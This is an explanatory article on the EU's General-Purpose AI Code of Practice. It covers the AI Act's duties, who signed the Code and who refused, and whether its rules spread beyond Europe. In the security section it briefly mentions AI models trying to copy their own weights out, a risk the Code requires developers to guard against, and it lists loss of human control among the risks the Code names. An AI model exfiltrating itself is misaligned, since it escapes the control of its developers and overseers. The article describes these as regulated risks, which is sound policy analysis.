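# The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and its effect on frontier developers worldwide

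## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and the Brussels effect

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that supply large AI models in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding general law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Most of the companies that train the strongest models are based outside the EU, so it matters whether the European rules change how they build and release models everywhere or only what they do and file for Europe.

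### The Brussels effect

The case for a worldwide effect usually starts from the work of Anu Bradford, a Columbia University law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how the EU's market spreads its rules beyond its borders. Companies want EU customers, and some find it easiest to follow EU rules everywhere, so the rules can spread without a treaty.

*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) separates two forms of the Brussels effect. De facto diffusion happens when companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it. De jure diffusion happens when other governments pass laws modelled on the EU's. The first can lead to the second through corporate lobbying, because a company that already bears the cost of an EU rule worldwide has a reason to want its domestic rivals bound by it too.

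Bradford's thesis sets five conditions for the effect:

1. Market size: leaving the EU market would cost a company more than complying.
2. Regulatory capacity: the EU has the expertise and the legal powers to write detailed rules and punish breaches.
3. Strict rules: the EU rule is at least as demanding as rules elsewhere, so a company that meets it generally meets the others.
4. Targets that cannot easily leave: the rule attaches to something that stays put, such as European consumers, so moving a factory or a head office is no escape.
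5. Non-divisibility: the company cannot, or cannot cheaply, keep one product or practice for the EU and another for elsewhere.

For example, a 2022 EU directive required new phones sold in the EU from the end of 2024 to charge through a USB-C port. The EU has some 450 million consumers, and national authorities can pull non-compliant devices from sale. The rule was stricter than those Apple faced in its other large markets. It applied to phones sold in the EU, so Apple could not avoid it by making them elsewhere, and a separate European iPhone would have meant designing, building and stocking a second version. Apple released the iPhone 15 with USB-C worldwide in September 2023. Whether AI models meet the same conditions as phones, especially the fifth, is disputed.

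### Which companies and models the Act covers

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to companies that supply these models to the EU market, wherever the companies are based. Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers "established or located within the Union or in a third country". A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

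The European Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly. Under the *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these rules, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (which lets other companies' software use the model). Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, unless an open-source exemption applies. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. On this reading, a developer that wants to avoid the duties for a model has to keep it, and services that depend on it, out of the EU.

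The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

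How many companies face the extra duties depends on whether the Commission updates the threshold as the technology advances. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and urged the Commission to use its power to change the threshold.

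### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties of every provider. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these duties.

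For models with systemic risk there is more. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their providers must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

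Both articles are short. Article 55 does not specify which risks to test for or how many days "undue delay" allows. The Code supplies these details.

### The Code on transparency and copyright

Independent experts drafted the Code in three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters address the obligations in Article 53 and apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter addresses those in Article 55 and applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models.

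The transparency chapter consists mostly of a Model Documentation Form. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Transparency Chapter*, a signatory must have the information in the form ready when it places a model on the market, and must keep old versions for ten years. Firms that build on the model receive the parts meant for them. If they need more information to understand the model or meet their own legal duties, the signatory must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The AI Office receives the parts meant for it only on request, and must state the legal basis and purpose of each request.

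The copyright chapter extends to an earlier stage of development, the collection of training data. EU law lets companies mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise that their web crawlers will not get around paywalls, will skip sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers, and will obey robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should avoid. They also commit to safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material, and to a contact point for complaints. Courts still decide whether a company that keeps these promises has complied with copyright law.

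### One model under the safety and security chapter

When a company notifies the Commission that it is training a model that will pass 10^25 FLOP, it has four weeks to confirm a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk, and must do so at least two weeks before release. The Framework defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards required at each tier. It must also include an estimate of when the company expects to build a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. The company must give the AI Office the unredacted document within five business days of confirming it.

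The Framework must also assign responsibility within the company, from board oversight down to the managers who run research and products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for doing this, which suggests that the wording left providers with questions.

The company runs lighter tests during training, at trigger points it set in advance, and a full assessment before release. The assessment always covers four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs. The company adds any others it identifies, then estimates how probable and how severe each is. Its testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous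 abilities as the people who might misuse the model. Under the chapter, 20 business days is enough time for most such evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is similarly safe to one that already meets the criteria for a reference model, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators.

The company then compares the results with its own tiers, leaving a safety margin. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The company makes this decision using criteria it wrote itself, and nothing in the chapter requires it to get the AI Office's approval before release.

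The company must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft and leaks. It sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups on the scale of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include AI models trying to copy themselves out. The chapter does not name state-backed hackers, though its phrase "other expected threat actors" could cover them. Required measures include encryption, background checks on staff and a register of every device that stores the weights. A model is exempt from these security requirements if it is weaker than one that anybody can already download.

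The main filing is the Model Report, which explains in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable. It also gives the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, describes the safeguards and their limits, and outlines the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the EU market, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the model goes on the market if it sends an interim report with the justification straight away.

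After release the company monitors how people use the model. If the model is among its most capable on the market, it updates the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
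| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger a report. Updates follow at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution.

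Little of this paperwork has to become public. Article 53 requires developers to publish the training-content summary, but the Code only encourages signatories to publish their model documentation and a summary of their copyright policy. The AI Office receives the full Framework and Model Report, while the public gets summaries, without sensitive commercial information, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Incident reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, and the chapter does not provide for publishing them. People outside the Commission therefore have to judge whether the Code has changed a company's conduct largely from summaries and the company's voluntary disclosures.

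### What signing changes

Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, but not a legal presumption of compliance. The Act reserves that presumption for companies that follow a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

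In practice, signing changes how the European Commission supervises a company. The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code promises that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to it. Non-signatories have to report their measures and explain why these suffice, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission can therefore use the Code to assess even a company that rejects it, as Meta did. A provider can also sign a single chapter, as xAI did with safety and security, but then has to prove compliance with the other duties by other means. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and a revised Code would need their signatures again.

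### Dates, powers and fines

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that day on. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Those powers allow the Commission to demand information, require a provider to reduce a risk, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also demand access to test the model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may extend to the weights and source code, and to every level of access that the company's own employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of infringement, before it opens formal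 proceedings. However, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough.

The maximum fine, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million. The limit counts sales outside the EU, although an order to withdraw a model covers only the EU market. The infringement must be intentional or negligent, and providers can also be fined for withholding information or model access. The Commission considers commitments made under the Code when setting the amount, and the EU's Court of Justice can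 cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

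## Who signed the Code and who refused

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and asked providers with a model already on the market to sign before 1 August, shortly before the duties took effect. On 1 August it announced 26 signatories, as Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had already said that it would not sign.

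### How the list has changed

The European Commission's first list of signatories included some of the world's largest technology companies and little-known firms such as Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing. One reason for the mix is that the Commission lets any "potential future provider" of a general-purpose model sign, even if it has no model yet.

By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and LINAGORA, a French open-source software company, had joined, and re-inventa had replaced Re-AuditIA on the list. On 1 August 2026 the Commission listed only 21 companies. AI Studio Delta was new, and eight others were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

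The Commission published no explanation with the shorter list. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission lists only companies that agree to be named, so a missing company may have withdrawn or may have chosen not to be listed. The names disappeared in the months before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Some small firms may have decided on review that they had no model the Code applied to, but this is a guess. None of the eight trains models near the frontier, so their absence from the list matters little for how the strongest models are built.

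The European Commission's list had the same 21 names in September 2026. Eight are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer. Cohere is Canadian. Mistral AI, Pleias and LINAGORA are French, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs are German, and Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb are Italian. The other four are AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Dweve and Open Hippo. For many of these companies, only the transparency and copyright chapters have much practical effect. A provider that has no systemic-risk model and no plans for one can still sign the safety chapter, but the Commission then expects it to say which of its models the chapter will cover.

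### Why companies signed

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit. OpenAI was the second, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It announced its decision on 11 July, one day after the Code was published. Its commitment was conditional on the AI Board, which represents the member states, approving the text without changes.

OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* gave two kinds of reason for signing. The first was commercial. EU countries are among OpenAI's top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers, and the company used the same announcement to launch a European expansion covering data centres, schools and government contracts. The second was that the Code fitted what OpenAI already did. The company said that signing "reinforces many of the industry-leading safety and transparency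 measures we have pioneered", and cited its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities that dates from 2023, and the system cards it publishes with major models. It was less positive about European regulation in general, which it thought had received too much attention, and it asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups.

Anthropic was the most positive of the large signatories. It wrote that the Code "advances the principles of transparency, safety and accountability" and that the required Safety and Security Frameworks build on Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. It mainly asked for the rules to stay flexible. Anthropic had revised its own policy several times in under two years as it learned from experience, and it noted that the industry was still working out how to assess some of the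 risks the Code lists.

Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, in a statement containing about as much criticism as support. *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* expressed hope that the Code "as applied" would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but warned that AI in Europe could suffer if the rules depart from EU copyright law, delay approvals or force companies to reveal trade secrets. Google still signed every part of the Code, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) noted.

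Google did not tie these worries to particular provisions, which makes them hard to check. The worry about trade secrets has some basis, because the AI Office receives the Framework and the Model Report almost entirely unredacted, though the public does not. The worry about approvals is harder to tie to a provision, because the safety chapter doesn't require companies to wait for the AI Office's permission, but the required evaluations could still delay a launch.

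Microsoft took longer to decide. On 18 July its president, Brad Smith, said that it would probably sign but still needed to read the documents (Foo, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, 2025). On 31 July it confirmed that it was signing. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CIO Dive (2025), Nanna-Louise Linde, its head of European government affairs, wrote that Microsoft wanted to build trust in its models and "demonstrate our long-standing compliance with EU law", and that it also thought the AI Act "would benefit from simplification".

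A company could sign the Code and keep lobbying to loosen the EU AI Act. How freely companies chose to sign is disputed. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. In a LinkedIn post, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Kaplan did not name the measures, so testing his claim requires choosing one from the Code and comparing it with the Act.

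Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter probably supports Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act, because it covers how a company should organise itself and Article 55 does not. According to the European Commission's October 2026 report, a signatory must define and assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. It must give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture".

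A lawyer for Meta could reasonably ask where the Act requires any of this, and what evidence would prove that a risk culture is healthy. The Commission's own report also gives some support to the complaint about legal uncertainty. The Commission published it 15 months after the Code to work out how Commitment 8 "should be interpreted", and identified the four responsibilities as the part most in need of clarification. The analysis relies on the purpose of the measures, general principles of EU law and practice in other safety-critical industries, as well as the wording itself.

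There is also a tactical argument for not signing. The Commission checks signatories against the Code, so a company that signs has more or less accepted the Code's interpretation of Article 55. Meta, which didn't sign, remains free to argue for a narrower one, before the EU's Court of Justice if necessary.

The official reply is that the Code helps providers meet their obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", in wording quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the Commission's formal assessment of 1 August 2025 links the Code's incident reporting to Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act and its cybersecurity measures to Article 55(1)(d).

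Commitment 8 has no such obvious counterpart. It seems to rest on the general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Act does not specify how to do that. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* presents this gap as the problem the Code exists to solve, since without the Code neither developers nor regulators could be sure whether developers were complying.

On this measure, Kaplan was right that the Code asks for things the Act does not mention. It is less clear that they go beyond the Act's scope, because a large company probably could not reliably reduce these risks if nobody in it were responsible for doing so. His argument about uncertainty looks weaker, because a company that rejects the Code has only the shorter and vaguer text of Article 55 to go by. Refusing to sign may not free Meta from the Code either, since it could still have to explain to the AI Office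 what it has in place of Commitment 8. The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* reports that a Commission spokesperson called the Code a "solid benchmark" and warned that companies using other means risk more scrutiny.

Kaplan also said that Meta shared the concerns of 45 European companies that the rules would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". The companies' open letter, published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act for both general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems. The companies complained in part that they were still waiting for guidelines and standards. They wrote the letter before the final Code came out, so it can't count as a verdict on the final text.

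The Commission rejected calls for a pause. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 4 July that "there is no grace period, there is no pause", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

Meta does not appear to have changed its mind since, and was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. That summer it did sign a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The Italian journalist Luca De Biase made Meta's signature the headline of his article, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026). That code is much narrower in scope and does not deal with systemic risk, so signing it concedes nothing on Kaplan's objections, but it does suggest that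 Meta has no general policy against EU codes. Meta also still deals with the regulator. In November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had informed it of the coming EU release of its Muse agent, according to *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026).

### xAI's partial signature

xAI accepted the safety and security chapter and turned down the other two. The company said that the Act and the Code "have a portion that promotes AI safety" but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

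xAI signed the chapter that involves far more work than the other two. The safety chapter obliges it to give the AI Office detailed reports on its most capable models, while the transparency chapter is mostly a form and the copyright chapter is short. But the copyright commitments affect which data a company can collect from the web and what its models may reproduce, and that could matter more to a developer than the hours spent on paperwork. xAI did not say which copyright provisions it objected to. It may have meant the contact point for complaints from rightsholders, since Article 53 of the Act requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law but does not mention complaints.

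xAI must still meet its duties under Article 53, but for the two chapters it rejected, it has to show the AI Office by other means that it does. On copyright, for example, it would have to show how it finds and respects the reservations of rightsholders who do not want their work mined. If it does this through a gap analysis against the Code, it will still have to discuss the rejected chapters in some detail.

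### The absence of Chinese developers

The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), have not signed the Code. Nationality does not seem to be an obstacle in itself, since the Chinese computer maker Lenovo has signed the separate code on AI-generated content.

The AI Act applies to these companies on the same terms as to American ones if they supply their models in the EU, though the open-source exemption may spare some of them the documentation duties. Because they have not signed the Code, the Commission has no commitments to check them against and has to ask each company what it does. The Code's backing among frontier developers is therefore almost entirely American and European.

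### What a signature commits a company to

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing in modest terms, saying that signatories "signal their intent to adhere" to the Code and in return get a simpler way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI described it similarly in a July 2025 update to its *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), saying it would use the Code to "demonstrate compliance with our relevant obligations under the EU AI Act".

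A signature is therefore a choice about how to comply with European law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not promise in their statements to apply the Code to models they offer elsewhere. Signatories can still face questions from the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Both companies had presented the Code as an extension of their existing policies, so if they follow the same practices in the United States, they may be doing so because of the Code or continuing what they did before.

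## The arguments for worldwide spread and for an effect limited to Europe

A company that complies with the AI Act in Europe still has to decide how to treat its models and customers elsewhere. Researchers began forecasting what companies would do in 2022, when the Act was a draft and the Code did not yet exist, and they disagreed from the start.

### The case for worldwide spread

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argued in detail that companies would likely follow parts of the EU's AI law outside Europe. They thought this was also possible for general-purpose models if compliance required fundamental changes to the models themselves. They worked mainly from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules for such models.

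Siegmann and Anderljung base much of their argument on how AI companies spend money. Training a large model is expensive, but serving it to one more customer is cheap. If a European rule affects an early stage of development, such as the choice of training data, a company that wants to ignore the rule elsewhere has to build a second model. They call this "early forking". Changes made late in development cost much less. When European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla limited Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

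The second part of the case is that Europe is too large a market to leave. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU at 15% or more of the world AI market, and two of the estimates they drew on were about 20% and 22%. Few large developers would give up that much revenue. But by the same figures, roughly four fifths of the market is outside the EU, so applying a European practice worldwide soon becomes expensive if it reduces sales elsewhere.

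Those who argue for worldwide spread also point to the fines, which are based on worldwide turnover. But a company that complies in Europe and does something else in America avoids the fine, so a large fine is mainly a reason to comply in Europe. It favours a single worldwide standard only indirectly, by raising the cost of mistakes such as serving the wrong version to a European customer. Siegmann and Anderljung expected such mistakes to be cheap to prevent, for instance by checking a customer's IP address.

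Voluntary codes have at least one precedent for worldwide spread, since Google and Facebook applied the EU's 2016 code of conduct on online hate speech globally. Siegmann and Anderljung see this as an example of how a few dominant companies can adopt the same standard without putting any of them at a competitive disadvantage to the others.

The Code's publication gave advocates of worldwide spread a more specific argument. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the Code would be valuable for global governance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Iradukunda that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Because customising a model for each market is costly, on this view the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for its signatories.

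### The company's choice as a comparison of costs

Siegmann and Anderljung set out the choice as an inequality between profits. In simplified form, a company compares three costs:

- One standard everywhere: the cost of meeting the duty for Europe, plus the extra cost of applying it elsewhere, including lost sales.
- Separate practice for Europe: the cost of meeting the duty for Europe, plus the cost of maintaining two versions.
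- Leaving Europe: the profit the company gives up there.

An expensive duty may drive a company out of Europe. A company that stays faces the same cost of meeting the duty there whether it applies the practice worldwide or only in Europe, so its choice depends on whether extending the practice costs less than maintaining two.

An example shows how the answer can differ between duties. All the figures in it are illustrative. Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of $50 billion, of which $7.5 billion comes from the EU, and makes $3 billion in profit there. It faces two duties:

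- **Testing the model before release** costs $100 million. Using the same tested model elsewhere adds $10 million, while maintaining a second, less tested model for other markets adds $300 million.
- **Finishing the risk report before launch** costs $20 million. Holding back the launch everywhere until the report is ready adds $200 million in lost sales, while launching elsewhere first adds $5 million.

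| Duty | One standard everywhere | Separate practice for Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | $110 million | $400 million |
| Report before launch | $220 million | $25 million |

The company's best option is to test one model for the whole world and launch it later in Europe than elsewhere. Doing both costs $135 million, far less than the $3 billion it would lose by leaving the European market.

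The company could also break the rules. The maximum fine would be 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. If the company expects a 10% chance of that fine, the expected cost is $150 million, slightly more than the cost of complying. At 5%, it is $75 million, and not complying would save money if fines were the only risk. But the company could also be ordered to withdraw the model, which could cost it much of its European profit. The case for worldwide spread therefore depends heavily on whether companies expect the Commission to use its powers.

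### Which duties a company can split by region

Non-divisibility is the most disputed of Bradford's conditions when applied to AI. Schwab and colleagues attribute to Joel Christoph the argument that AI does not meet it. To comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no economic reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. An AI company, by contrast, can offer the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models, because the duty to reduce their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) says a developer's compliance team can prepare a package for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere could also accept.

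The Code's rules on collecting training data are probably the hardest to apply only in Europe, because the data go into a single model that serves every market. If a website's owner has reserved the rights to its content, a company that wanted to use that content only for American customers would have to train a second model. The Code's safeguards against reproducing protected works are easier to limit to Europe, because a company can filter the model's answers differently in each region.

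Protection of the weights is also hard to limit to Europe. Securing only the European copies would achieve very little, because a thief could copy the same model from a data centre in Texas.

Pre-release testing is a more complicated case. A test result applies to the model wherever people use it, and if the company retrains the model because of a bad result, all its customers get the change. But a company could launch in the United States while the tests were running and wait for the results only before launching in Europe. Companies can also vary some safeguards by region, such as filters outside the model that block dangerous requests.

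Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would often apply new risk management systems worldwide, because most of the cost is in setting them up. They cite an estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 upfront and about €71,400 a year for a quality management system under the 2021 proposal, which is very little for a frontier developer. But some of the costs of monitoring after release grow with the number of users. They compare this monitoring to content moderation at Facebook, which employed between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators according to one 2021 report.

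Companies can easily handle release dates, product features, filings and incident reports differently in Europe. A company can switch a feature off for European accounts or launch there a month later, and it can send its Model Report to no regulator but the AI Office. However, Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a European risk assessment may uncover a fault that the company then feels it has to fix everywhere, partly because an American court could ask why it knew of the problem and did nothing. They also suggest, more speculatively, that a company might separate its products and risk teams to avoid this.

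Iradukunda and Christoph can therefore both be right about different duties. There is a strong argument for a worldwide baseline on training data, security of the model weights and most testing, and for separate European compliance on launch dates, features and reports.

### Reasons to expect a limited effect

Alex Engler was more sceptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). He expected the Act to change AI on international platforms much more than software built for local use. LinkedIn would struggle to isolate a European version because its algorithms learn from a network of users in many countries. A firm that builds separate hiring tools for different clients could apply the EU rules only to the tools used in Europe. Engler wrote that code is far more flexible than manufacturing, where running one conveyor belt saves money.

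Engler made this forecast before the EU had agreed its rules for general-purpose models. It covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. For frontier models, however, his own test arguably supports worldwide spread, because a model that serves customers in many countries from one set of weights looks more like LinkedIn than like a hiring tool built for a single client.

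Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) calls AI applications "far from non-divisible", because providers can adapt them to different markets. This too is mainly an argument about products, and it applies less to duties about the training or security of the underlying model.

Crum's broader argument, which is harder to answer, draws on the theory of experimentalist governance, in which several jurisdictions face the same uncertain problem, try different rules, watch each other's results and copy what seems to work. The AI Act fits this theory fairly well. It mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the details to standards and codes, and Crum expected the firms and experts who wrote the codes to draw on experience outside the EU. If influence runs in both directions, similar practices in Europe and the United States do not show that Europe exported them.

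Crum also doubts that fines will come quickly, since the Act gives companies several chances to respond and correct a problem first. The GDPR's enforcement record is mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung count 990 fines and penalties by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon, but they also cite a finding that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland's regulator were unresolved. Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises model providers itself, so no single national authority can hold up enforcement in the same way. This arrangement also gives governments opposed to the rules a single body to pressure.

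The US government is the most important of these. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it accused international governance bodies of promoting burdensome regulations and vague "codes of conduct" (Mok, 2025, *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*). Crum notes that objections to EU digital rules and to penalties for breaking them feature prominently in the government's communication. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

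American pressure makes a breach less risky by lowering the chance of a fine or a withdrawal order, but it does not make it easier to train two models or to protect only some copies of the weights. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule despite this pressure, although in mid-2025 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) thought a delay of 12 to 24 months was the most probable outcome. It is still uncertain whether the pressure will soften enforcement.

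### Foreign laws as a separate question

Some of the evidence against a Brussels effect concerns foreign governments and has little bearing on companies. In another article, CEPA researcher Anda Bologa found that few governments were copying the Act. Canada and Brazil were still drafting similar frameworks. South Korea had passed a law that borrowed some of the EU's language but capped fines at about €21,000.

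*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) gives several reasons to expect the Act's rules to have limited spread. Some countries lack the expertise to apply such rules, and others want their own. Companies may lobby against EU-style laws if they find them too burdensome or can deal with them by offering separate products. Of these reasons, only the offering of separate products directly concerns what companies do outside Europe. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* adds that the Act covers malicious uses of AI unevenly, which makes it a weaker model for other legislators.

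Some critics accept that the EU influences foreign governments but object to that influence. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the mandatory adoption of EU-style digital rules "regulatory imperialism" for many countries. On the duties that matter most for frontier models, though, the evidence supports sceptics of that influence. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that none outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

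Companies could still follow the EU's rules in countries without similar laws. Bologa concedes that a few large companies might find it cheaper to build once to EU specifications. The lack of similar laws makes de facto diffusion easier to recognise, because a developer that applies the EU's testing rules in a country that has none is not simply obeying local law. But it also weakens one reason for a common standard, because a compliance package that many regulators would accept is less useful if few of them ask for one.

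### Whether the Code wrote down existing practice

A third view is that leading developers may follow much of the Code worldwide, but probably not because of the EU. On this view, the Code's drafters largely wrote down what these companies already did, so the fact that a company's conduct matches the Code does not prove European influence.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements on signing give this view some support, although companies have an interest in saying they already comply, since it makes them look responsible and compliance look easy. The idea predates the Code. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought it plausible that some general models from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already met many of the requirements then proposed for high-risk systems.

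The main reply is that a legal duty stops companies from dropping a practice they adopted voluntarily. A developer can abandon its own testing policy when a rival launches first or money runs short. Once the law requires the tests, a developer that abandons them is in breach in Europe, and if it cannot easily maintain a separate practice there, it has a reason to keep the tests worldwide. The duty also applies to developers that never had the practice, including those that refused to sign the Code.

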